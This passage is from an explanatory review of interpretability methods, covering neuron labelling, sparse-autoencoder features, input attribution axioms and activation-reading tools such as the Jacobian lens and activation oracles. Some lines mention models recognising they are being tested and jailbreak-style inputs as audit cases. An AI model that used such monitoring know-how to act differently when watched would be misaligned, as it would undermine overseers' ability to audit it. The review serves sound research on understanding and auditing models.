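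A wrong label can also get a high score. Each score is based on ten passages, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%. The label would therefore nearly always get a perfect score, even though one of the two years it names doesn't activate the neuron.

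### Huang and colleagues' test of the best labels

Huang and colleagues took 300 labels at random from those that scored at least 0.8 and tested each in two ways. The observational test checks whether the neuron is active on everything the label covers and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers also searched a large body of text for places where the neuron was active, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the words there fitted the label. This gives two measures:

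precision = texts that fit the label and activate the neuron ÷ all texts that fit the label

recall = texts that fit the label and activate the neuron ÷ all texts that activate the neuron

The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. So the neurons were inactive on about a third of the texts their labels covered, and the labels covered only half of the texts that activated the neurons. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 when labels were paired with random neurons. Huang and colleagues still thought it would be risky to depend on the labels.

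Some labels sound right but miss what the neuron does. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tended to be inactive on days of the week without "on" before them. Another, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about equally active on sentences about major changes. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels with errors of this kind and found at least six where the neuron responded to the opposite of its label. More often, the neuron responded to a separate but coherent concept that the label left out, as superposition would predict.

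The researchers counted any activation above zero, so some of these errors may have been weak activations with little effect on the model. But that doesn't explain the neuron that responded equally to minor and major changes.

The intervention test checks whether the model uses the neuron for the concept in its label. Suppose the label is "years" and GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers then replace the neuron's value with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran such swaps on tasks about numbers, verbs, places and other concepts that together covered 27% of the labels. They swapped increasingly large sets of neurons as well as single ones, adding those with the highest-scoring labels first.

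On most tasks, swapping these neurons had about as much effect as swapping the same number of random ones. On numbers, the labelled neurons did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons the researchers had picked for being most active on the relevant words and least active on others. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the effect. So the layer did contain neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the labels didn't identify them.

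Huang and colleagues also found no task where changing a single neuron reliably changed the answer. This is weaker evidence against relying on single neurons, because many neurons may contribute to the same function, and the rest can compensate for the loss of one. Shone and Dunlap later found in other models that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

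### The argument for going back

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence. He had started the OpenAI labelling project and worked on some of the early studies of polysemantic neurons, and he now works at the AI startup Goodfire. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape both share.

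The essay's better evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, which has almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata added ordinary architectural improvements from later years, kept the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts to share them, the smallest networks should have had the most mixed neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This counts against superposition in that model, but it rests on Cammarata's own judgement of what is readable and concerns images rather than text.

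For language models, Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Neurons in these models can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, and each sign is called a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

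Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The second condition is a serious problem because a determined researcher can find something in common between almost any two things. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, seemed polysemantic until somebody thought of a description broad enough to cover both. The number of things a neuron appears to respond to is therefore weak evidence of reliability unless the descriptions also predict what the neuron does.

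Shone and Dunlap avoid some of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron adds to the model instead of what activates it. Each neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed list of numbers, *w*, to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to:

contribution = activation × *w*

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are otherwise unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John". The neuron's automated label, which describes only what activates it, doesn't include "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

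Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that superposition happens in the residual stream rather than in MLP neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that if the neurons were also in superposition, interference would create too much noise. Her argument is mostly theoretical. If it is right, single neurons could be readable even though the activations that pass between layers are not, and tools for untangling those activations would still be needed.

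### Goodfire's tests on a modern model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) presented Goodfire's technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published in November with Cammarata as a co-author. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model, in which many neurons belong to groups called experts and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each word.

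They first measured how many activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each run of the model. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on the rest of the network came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so a label that is accurate only for these extreme values could still cover most of what the neuron does. But 2.9% is an average, and some less common behaviour could depend heavily on weak activations without changing it much.

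The paper next examined how many roles each neuron has. For different texts, it traced which earlier parts of the network drove the neuron and which later parts used its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one whose causal effect far outweighed the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Some neurons remained genuinely polysemantic.

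Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways.

In a detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire, meaning become strongly active, in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the non-activating passages were random text. This is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles the description. It would be harder to tell a passage about Colorado that activates the neuron from one about Utah that doesn't.

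In a simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation word by word. The researchers switched the neuron off, put the predicted values in its place, and measured how much of the damage this undid. The predicted values undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could undo. For example, if switching off a neuron did 100 units of damage and the best possible replacement could undo 80, the predicted values would undo about 58. The result applies only where the neuron is strongly active.

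A model used the descriptions to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. This tests the descriptions' predictions on new data. It shows that a description names something that activates the neuron, but not that it names everything that does.

These descriptions have passed much harder tests than GPT-4's did in 2023. The simulation test intervenes on the model instead of only checking which texts activate a neuron, but it measures something different from Huang and colleagues' swaps. A description can predict a neuron's values well enough to restore the neuron's small effect on the loss, even if swapping that neuron's value on "The year after 2023 is" doesn't change the answer. The Goodfire result therefore supports the claim that a description captures when the neuron is strongly active and that those activations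 matter, but not the claim that the neuron stores the model's knowledge of years.

### What the critics dispute

The first critics responded to Cammarata's essay, before the technical study came out. *Media Monitor* lists three. Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of Huang and colleagues' paper, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton's objection would hold even if every label were right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from knowing how the neurons produce an answer together.

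inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, went on to check the sparsity figures. In Goodfire's test, the model kept its strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 7.8%. But the model also has a shared expert that is active for every word, and Goodfire left that one alone. Once inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together brought the share down to 12% for the same rise in loss.

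The same study then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per word or word fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

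Nobody can read 286,000 labels to understand one prediction. A defender of neurons can answer that nobody needs to, because most questions are about one behaviour, and a circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller. Arora and colleagues traced such circuits directly through neurons and found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features. Still, the table is evidence against treating 7.8% as a small number of things to understand.

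inneratom-ai also found that neurons in experts can look more selective than they are. The router sends each expert similar words, so a neuron measured only on those words seems to respond to a narrow range. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting words by similarity without the router made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the word itself.

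In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) returns to the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues raised, and points out that Goodfire's results depend on which texts it tested. The author suggests trying gibberish, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, system prompts and attempts to bypass the model's safety training. If labels hold on ordinary text but fail on these, they will be least reliable in the unusual cases that safety researchers most want to understand.

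### Why 95% accuracy can still mean mostly false alarms

Detection accuracy also depends on how rare the firing is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a label correctly predicts 95% of a neuron's firings and wrongly predicts a firing on 5% of the passages where the neuron doesn't fire. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of passage, the label would be 95% accurate. But suppose the neuron fires on only 1 passage in 1,000. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the results would be:

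| | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label predicts firing | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Label predicts no firing | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,090 predicted firings, only 95 are real, or about 2%. In general:

share of predicted firings that are real = (hit rate × frequency) ÷ [hit rate × frequency + false-alarm rate × (1 − frequency)]

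If the neuron fired on 3 passages in 100 instead, the share of predicted firings that were real would rise to about 37%. For a neuron that fires on 1 passage in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the predicted firings to be real.

This matters most when somebody uses labels to predict which neurons will fire on new text. When a researcher has already seen the neuron fire and reads the label to learn why, the risk is instead that the label doesn't cover this firing. The false-alarm rate doesn't measure that risk, so the researcher needs to know the label's recall, ideally on text like the passage in question.

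### Learned features as the rival unit

Learned features gained support because they looked much easier to label than single neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons in a small model into more than 4,000 features, and a person rated samples of both without knowing which was which. The features scored much higher. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

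Researchers score feature labels much as they score neuron labels. Some predict activations from the label and compute a correlation. Others use a simpler task called detection, in which a model reads the label and decides which passages activate the feature. Both have the same base-rate problem as neuron scoring. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested the labels of an SAE with 131,000 features on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. Only about 50 of those features are active at a time.

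Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, used the labels to predict which features were active at the end of a passage. It correctly ruled out about 90% of the inactive features but wrongly predicted that the other 13,000 or so were active. It found only 42% of the active ones, or about 21 of the 50, so roughly one in 600 of the features it predicted to be active actually was. EleutherAI estimated that the model would have to rule out at least 99.9% of inactive features for the labels to be usable for this purpose. Predictions of how strongly a feature was active were also poor, with correlations of about 0.2 at best.

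EleutherAI also found that labels based only on the texts that activated a feature most strongly identified 34% of active features, compared with 42% for labels based on texts with a range of activation strengths. Focusing on strong activations can therefore make a label less complete, which is a reason to be careful with neuron descriptions that work best on strong activations.

These results don't show that neurons are easier to label than features. EleutherAI used a small, older model to make predictions, while Goodfire used AI agents that could run experiments, and their tasks differed. A fair comparison would use the same labeller for neurons and features, and test the labels on the same passages.

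More direct comparisons of the units have given mixed results. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. However, EleutherAI cites a test in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 increased the loss as much as cutting the model's training compute by 90% would have. SAEs can also produce readable features from networks with random weights, and they have done worse than simple probes on some practical tasks.

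Using neurons doesn't require a second model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods.

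The best unit may turn out to be a small group of neurons. Huang and colleagues favoured studying groups in 2023, and Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, by Shafran, Geiger and Geva, builds features from such groups, partly because SAEs often struggle in causal tests. Using groups keeps the explanation tied to parts the model really has, without requiring any single neuron to represent a whole concept.

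## The view that input attributions can be trusted when they carry guarantees

Input attributions describe only how a model's output depends on its input, so they avoid the choice between neurons and learned features. Their defenders claim that some methods provably satisfy stated conditions, called axioms, and that these axioms determine what a score means. They don't claim that every picture of highlighted words is reliable. Critics reply that the axioms guarantee less than most users think.

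### Four ways to score an input

Suppose a model turns inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ into an output *F*(*x*), such as the margin for "negative" in the film review. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly:

gradient score of *i* = ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ at the input *x*

Occlusion, also known as leave-one-out, removes one input and measures the difference:

occlusion score of *i* = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* with input *i* removed)

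Integrated gradients and Shapley values compare the whole input with a baseline *b*, which is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which collect the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

integrated gradient of *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

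Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, so the integral is the average slope along the line. Approximating the integral usually takes 20 to 300 steps.

Shapley values come from economics, where they divide the cost of a project among the participants. The inputs switch from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in output when it switches. The change can depend on the order, so the method averages over all orders:

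Shapley value of *i* = average over all orders of [*F* just after *i* switches − *F* just before *i* switches]

Even 20 words can be put in more than two billion billion orders, so researchers use a sample of them. A language model represents each input word as a list of numbers called an embedding. For gradient methods, researchers typically score each number and add up the scores for each word.

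### What the axioms guarantee

The most important axiom is completeness, which integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy:

sum of all scores = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*b*)

The margin for the film review was 3.0. If the margin for the baseline is 0.2, completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference, 2.8. The scores given earlier for "dull", "cannot" and "brilliant" were 1.8, 0.9 and −0.6, which add up to 2.1, so the other words must account for the remaining 0.7. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), each score then represents a portion of the change in output. A plain gradient is a slope, so it doesn't represent a portion of that change.

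Integrated gradients also satisfy several other axioms:

- An input that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- If a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have the same values get the same score.

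The only methods that satisfy completeness and the first three of these axioms are those that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, or average over several such paths. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that also treats interchangeable inputs equally. They turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test input.

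The method also helped researchers find faults in networks. One network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, the method gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, and the researchers traced this to a flaw in the network's design.

Completeness alone is a weak requirement, though. A method that gave all 2.8 points to the first word of every review would satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the scores add up, but this check mainly catches calculation errors, such as using too few steps.

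The rule about networks with identical outputs also limits what attributions can reveal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) objects that several explanations can fit the same inputs and outputs equally well, but that is no reason to doubt claims about inputs and outputs alone.

### One function, several correct answers

The same input can get very different scores depending on the comparison. Consider the function

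*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

with both inputs equal to 1. Suppose *x*₁ is 1 if a review contains "dull" and *x*₂ is 1 if it contains "tedious". Either word is enough to bring the output to its maximum of 1, and the other then adds nothing.

Both gradients are 0, because the inputs add up to 2 and a slight change to either leaves the output at 1. Occlusion also gives 0 for each word, since *f*(0, 1) and *f*(1, 0) are both 1. Removing both words takes the output from 1 to 0, so someone would be wrong to conclude from these scores that neither word matters.

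With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients follows a line along which both inputs equal α, as α goes from 0 to 1. The function on this line is min(1, 2α), which rises until α reaches 0.5 and then stays flat. The slope for each input is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, an average of 0.5. Each input moves by 1, so each gets a score of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

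The baseline (1, 0) represents a review that already contains "dull". The value of *x*₁ doesn't change, so its score is 0. The value of *x*₂ rises from 0 to 1, but the output is already at its maximum, so the slope is 0 and *x*₂ also scores 0.

| Method | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ | Sum | Change in output from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | No baseline |
| Occlusion, one word at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 if both words go |
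| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these scores are correct. The scores of 0.5 divide the difference between a review with both words and a review with neither. The zeros from the baseline (1, 0) show that "tedious" adds nothing once "dull" is there. An attribution is therefore incomplete unless it states its baseline.

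Two methods that satisfy completeness can give different attributions even with the same baseline. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attribute the whole change to *x*₁, because it is always the smaller input along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output rises only once both inputs have switched from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective.

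Text poses a further problem because it has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting every embedding to zero. They concede that this is not a valid input, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. The scores still add up, but they divide the difference between the model's output for a real review and its output for an input that nobody could write.

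### Maps that hardly change when the network does

In the best-known early criticism, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps for image classifiers depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values in stages, from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. They also trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

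Gradient maps changed a lot in both tests. But maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that discards negative values, barely changed in the first test even when every weight was random, so they can't explain what a network has learned. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image tool that uses no trained model.

The integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomization, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers became random. The outline survived because the method multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the picture shows through whatever the weights are. Anyone judging the maps by eye could have missed the change in signs.

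A defender can reply that integrated gradients still satisfy completeness on a random network, so the scores divide up that network's output correctly. On this reading, the result is a reason not to judge maps by eye, but it doesn't refute the method.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, found that the results of sanity checks also depend on the task. Its images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Maps from trained networks highlighted that object and looked different from maps of random networks, and even guided backpropagation passed the check.

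### The impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to decide what to change. A loan applicant who sees a positive score for income may conclude that a higher income would improve the chance of approval. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this inference is unreliable for any method that satisfies completeness and linearity (the paper's version of the axiom about sums of models). Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular tool for computing Shapley values, satisfy both.

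For example, suppose a model's only input is income. Completeness then requires income's score to equal the model's output at the applicant's income minus its output at the baseline income. If the predicted chance of approval is 0.2 at the baseline, rises to 0.9, and then falls to 0.7 at the applicant's income, the score is 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5, even though earning slightly more would lower the chance. A second model whose prediction rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.7 would give the same score, so the applicant can't tell from the score which model is in use.

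The theorem treats this as a hypothesis test. The user starts from a hypothesis, such as that the output rises with income, and decides from the score alone whether to reject it. Specificity is the probability of keeping the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false, each for the worst case among the possible models. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

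Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so the score is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof requires that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about, and that the models are flexible enough to bend between that range and the baseline, as neural networks are. Whatever the function does near the applicant's income, it can then bend at incomes further away so that the score takes any chosen value.

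Attributions might work better on real networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets.

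Despite the theorem, gradients are reliable for small enough changes, and every method considered in the paper works for linear models. The proof also assumes that an input can take more than a few values, so it does not cover words that are either present or absent. But scores can mislead in that case too. For the function min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), a word with a score of 0.5 can be removed without changing the output.

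When two inputs are highly correlated, retraining a model can swap their places in a ranking of importance, even if the new model is just as accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be at once faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the central argument. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know which factors matter in general, but less so for someone explaining one answer from one fixed model.

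### Disagreement between methods and the dispute over attention

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen attribution methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods. On a news classifier, they compared the 11 highest-scoring words from each method, and for most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the words had the same rank in both. On images, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was 0.001.

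Some disagreement between explanations is unavoidable, but the larger problem is that users didn't know how to choose between them. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to decide.

Attention weights set how much a model attends to each word, and many people read them as attributions. They add up to 1 whatever the output is, so they have no completeness guarantee, and the dispute over them did not concern methods that have one.

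Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied attention in LSTMs, an older type of language network. One network labelled a film review negative and gave a high weight to "waste". Very different weights, which emphasised words such as "was" more, left the output unchanged at 0.01. For film reviews, the ranking of words by attention correlated at only 0.37 with the ranking by gradients, and at about 0.3 with the ranking by leave-one-out.

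Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted the alternative weights separately for each review, so no trained model had produced them. The existence of other weights also doesn't rule out attention as one of several possible explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained networks to produce alternative weights, and tested different sets of weights in a simpler classifier that looked at each word in isolation. On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. So the original weights contained information about which words were important. On one medical dataset, however, the alternatives worked just as well. The experiments give a reason to treat attention weights as a clue to which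 words matter, but they don't show that a weight measures a word's share of the output.

### Deletion tests on language models

Those studies predate current language models, which researchers mostly test by deleting words. Two common measures are:

comprehensiveness = *F*(full text) − *F*(text without the top-scoring words)

sufficiency = *F*(full text) − *F*(top-scoring words alone)

Suppose the margin for the film review is 3.0. It falls to 0.5 if we remove "dull" and "cannot", and to 2.6 if we keep only those two words. Comprehensiveness is then 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5, and sufficiency is 3.0 − 2.6 = 0.4. A good attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

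*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deleted whole sentences from prompts for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. Its graphs link pieces of text, unlike the attribution graphs over internal features described earlier. On two question datasets, its method beat a simpler one in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. Such tests assume that removing high-scoring text makes the original output less likely. That assumption fails when a review contains both "dull" and "tedious" and the test removes only one.

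Deletion also produces unnatural text. Without its two top-scoring words, the second sentence of the review becomes "The plot is, and even the brilliant music rescue it." If the margin collapses, it may be because the words mattered or because the model has rarely seen such broken sentences. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many programs insert a placeholder instead of deleting the word. This keeps the length the same, but the placeholder may be just as unfamiliar to the model.

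The score can also depend on how much text a test removes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a softer test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Sufficiency is reversed in this test, so higher scores are better. On film reviews, integrated gradients kept 18 words on average and scored 0.089. Random attributions scored higher, at 0.132, simply because they kept more of the review, at 80 words.

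Huang and Chan therefore rescaled the attributions so that every method kept the same number of words on average. Integrated gradients then beat random attributions on sufficiency for both models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On comprehensiveness, they beat random attributions for one model, 0.864 to 0.779, and tied at 0.499 for the other. Most methods beat random attributions only when the test retained more than half of the words. The researchers can't tell whether the models needed that much context or the methods had ranked the top words wrongly. Their test also replaces embeddings with zeros, so it doesn't solve the problem of unnatural inputs.

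### A test with known answers

Researchers can avoid deletion if they already know which text the model used. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) created such cases by giving models false information. For example, a model knows that Newport County, a Welsh football club, has its headquarters in Newport, but a passage in the prompt places them in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so a good attribution should give the passage high scores. If a second passage names Calgary, researchers can tell from the answer which passage the model used.

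Sun and colleagues tested four methods on five language models and four datasets. Integrated gradients and attention weights were inaccurate in most situations. The best method, MechLight, is based on the attention heads that matter most for using the prompt. But all four methods became less accurate as the passages grew longer. Integrated gradients and occlusion also tended to favour the later passage, while attention weights and MechLight favoured the earlier one.

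This result is harder for defenders to dismiss than a poor deletion score. Completeness held on these prompts, as it always does, yet the scores often failed to identify the passage that the answer came from. A different baseline might have helped, since Bilodeau and colleagues found that the choice of baseline affected how well integrated gradients worked. But they point out that users can't know the right baseline in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

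### Checking a named comparison

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would rather have experts verify a model's outputs than rely on such scores to earn users' trust. They argue that a post hoc explanation must differ from the model it explains, so it is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

The defenders' best reply is to make a narrower claim, such as "Replacing 'dull' with 'simple' lowers the margin by at least 1.5 points." Two runs of the model are enough to check this, whereas "'Dull' is the most important word" specifies no comparison, so it is unclear what would count against it. The objection from Afroogh and colleagues has little force against the narrower claim, which isn't meant to describe the model's whole computation. The new sentence is also natural English, unlike the one left by deletion. The choice of replacement still matters,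 because replacing "dull" with "gripping" would add praise as well as remove a complaint.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this restriction into its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only for a particular model, a particular set of interventions and a stated margin of error. Its scores must predict the effects of those interventions, and the interventions must be valid. For masking, valid means that the model's training included masked text. Gradients don't predict the effects because they describe much smaller changes than people have in mind. Ordinary deletion methods use interventions that aren't valid. Developers can fix that by training a model on masked text, but this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

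Direct checks can require many model runs when many inputs may act together. In an example by Bilodeau and colleagues, a user wants to know whether changing ten inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Even if the output never changes faster than the inputs, a test that raises no false alarms and detects over 90% of real effects needs about 20,000 runs. There are more than a million ways to delete words from a 20-word review. Attributions help users choose which changes to try first.

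A researcher should also try changing some of the low-scoring words, since the attribution may have missed something. In the trailer story, replacing "dull" would show that the attribution was wrong, but the researcher would have to replace "trailer" to find out what the model was using. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that people can manipulate attributions without changing the model's prediction.

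## The view that text read from activations gives leads and not findings

Input attributions leave out what happens between the input and the answer. Several methods fill part of that gap by turning activations into words. Their output is easier to read than a circuit diagram, and it can point to things nobody thought to look for. But the words come from a second system built to read the model, and that system makes mistakes. Anthropic, which developed NLAs, therefore uses their text to form hypotheses and tests these by other methods. Critics reply that other tests may not exist in the most important cases.

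### Single words and answers to questions

The simplest method is the logit lens. After its last layer, a language model multiplies the activation by a table of numbers called the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token (a word or word fragment). The logit lens applies the same table to an activation *a* from an earlier layer:

token scores = *U* × *a*

This works only as far as the earlier layer arranges information in the same way as the last one. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), adds a correction:

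token scores = *U* × *J* × *a*

Both formulas leave out a rescaling step. *J* is a table of slopes, each measuring how much one number in a late layer changes when one number in the earlier activation changes slightly. Researchers compute these slopes at many positions in many texts and average them. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and in the last layer the first number raised the score for "red" and the second raised the score for "green". If later layers usually turned a middle-layer activation of (1, 0) into (0, 1), the logit lens would read (1, 0) as "red". The Jacobian lens would read it as "green", the word that activation usually leads the model to produce.

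Because *J* is an average, the lens shows what an activation usually leads to, not necessarily what it leads to on a particular prompt. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that some positions also produce very noisy slopes that distort the average. Its J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate *J* to each, and combines the *J*s with weights that mostly exclude clusters with poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, J++ found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

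*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, describes the Jacobian lens as limited but useful for tasks such as forming hypotheses about odd behaviour during an audit. One limit is that both lenses produce only lists of tokens. If "test" is near the top, the model may have recognised that someone is testing it, but it may also be reading about a test or about to write the word.

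An activation oracle is a language model trained to write whole-sentence answers to questions about another model's activations. *LatentQA* describes a way to build the training data, which pair activations with questions and answers. The researchers know the answers because they wrote the prompts. For example, they instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, take an activation from later in the conversation, and train the oracle to name the topic.

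The wording of a question can affect an oracle's answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. One oracle was asked about a reply to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, and it invented a reason about making brand names memorable. A question can also suggest a sensible answer. If a researcher asks whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle may say yes because that is a reasonable guess. An NLA receives no question, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a theme that appears in its text.

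### How researchers train an NLA

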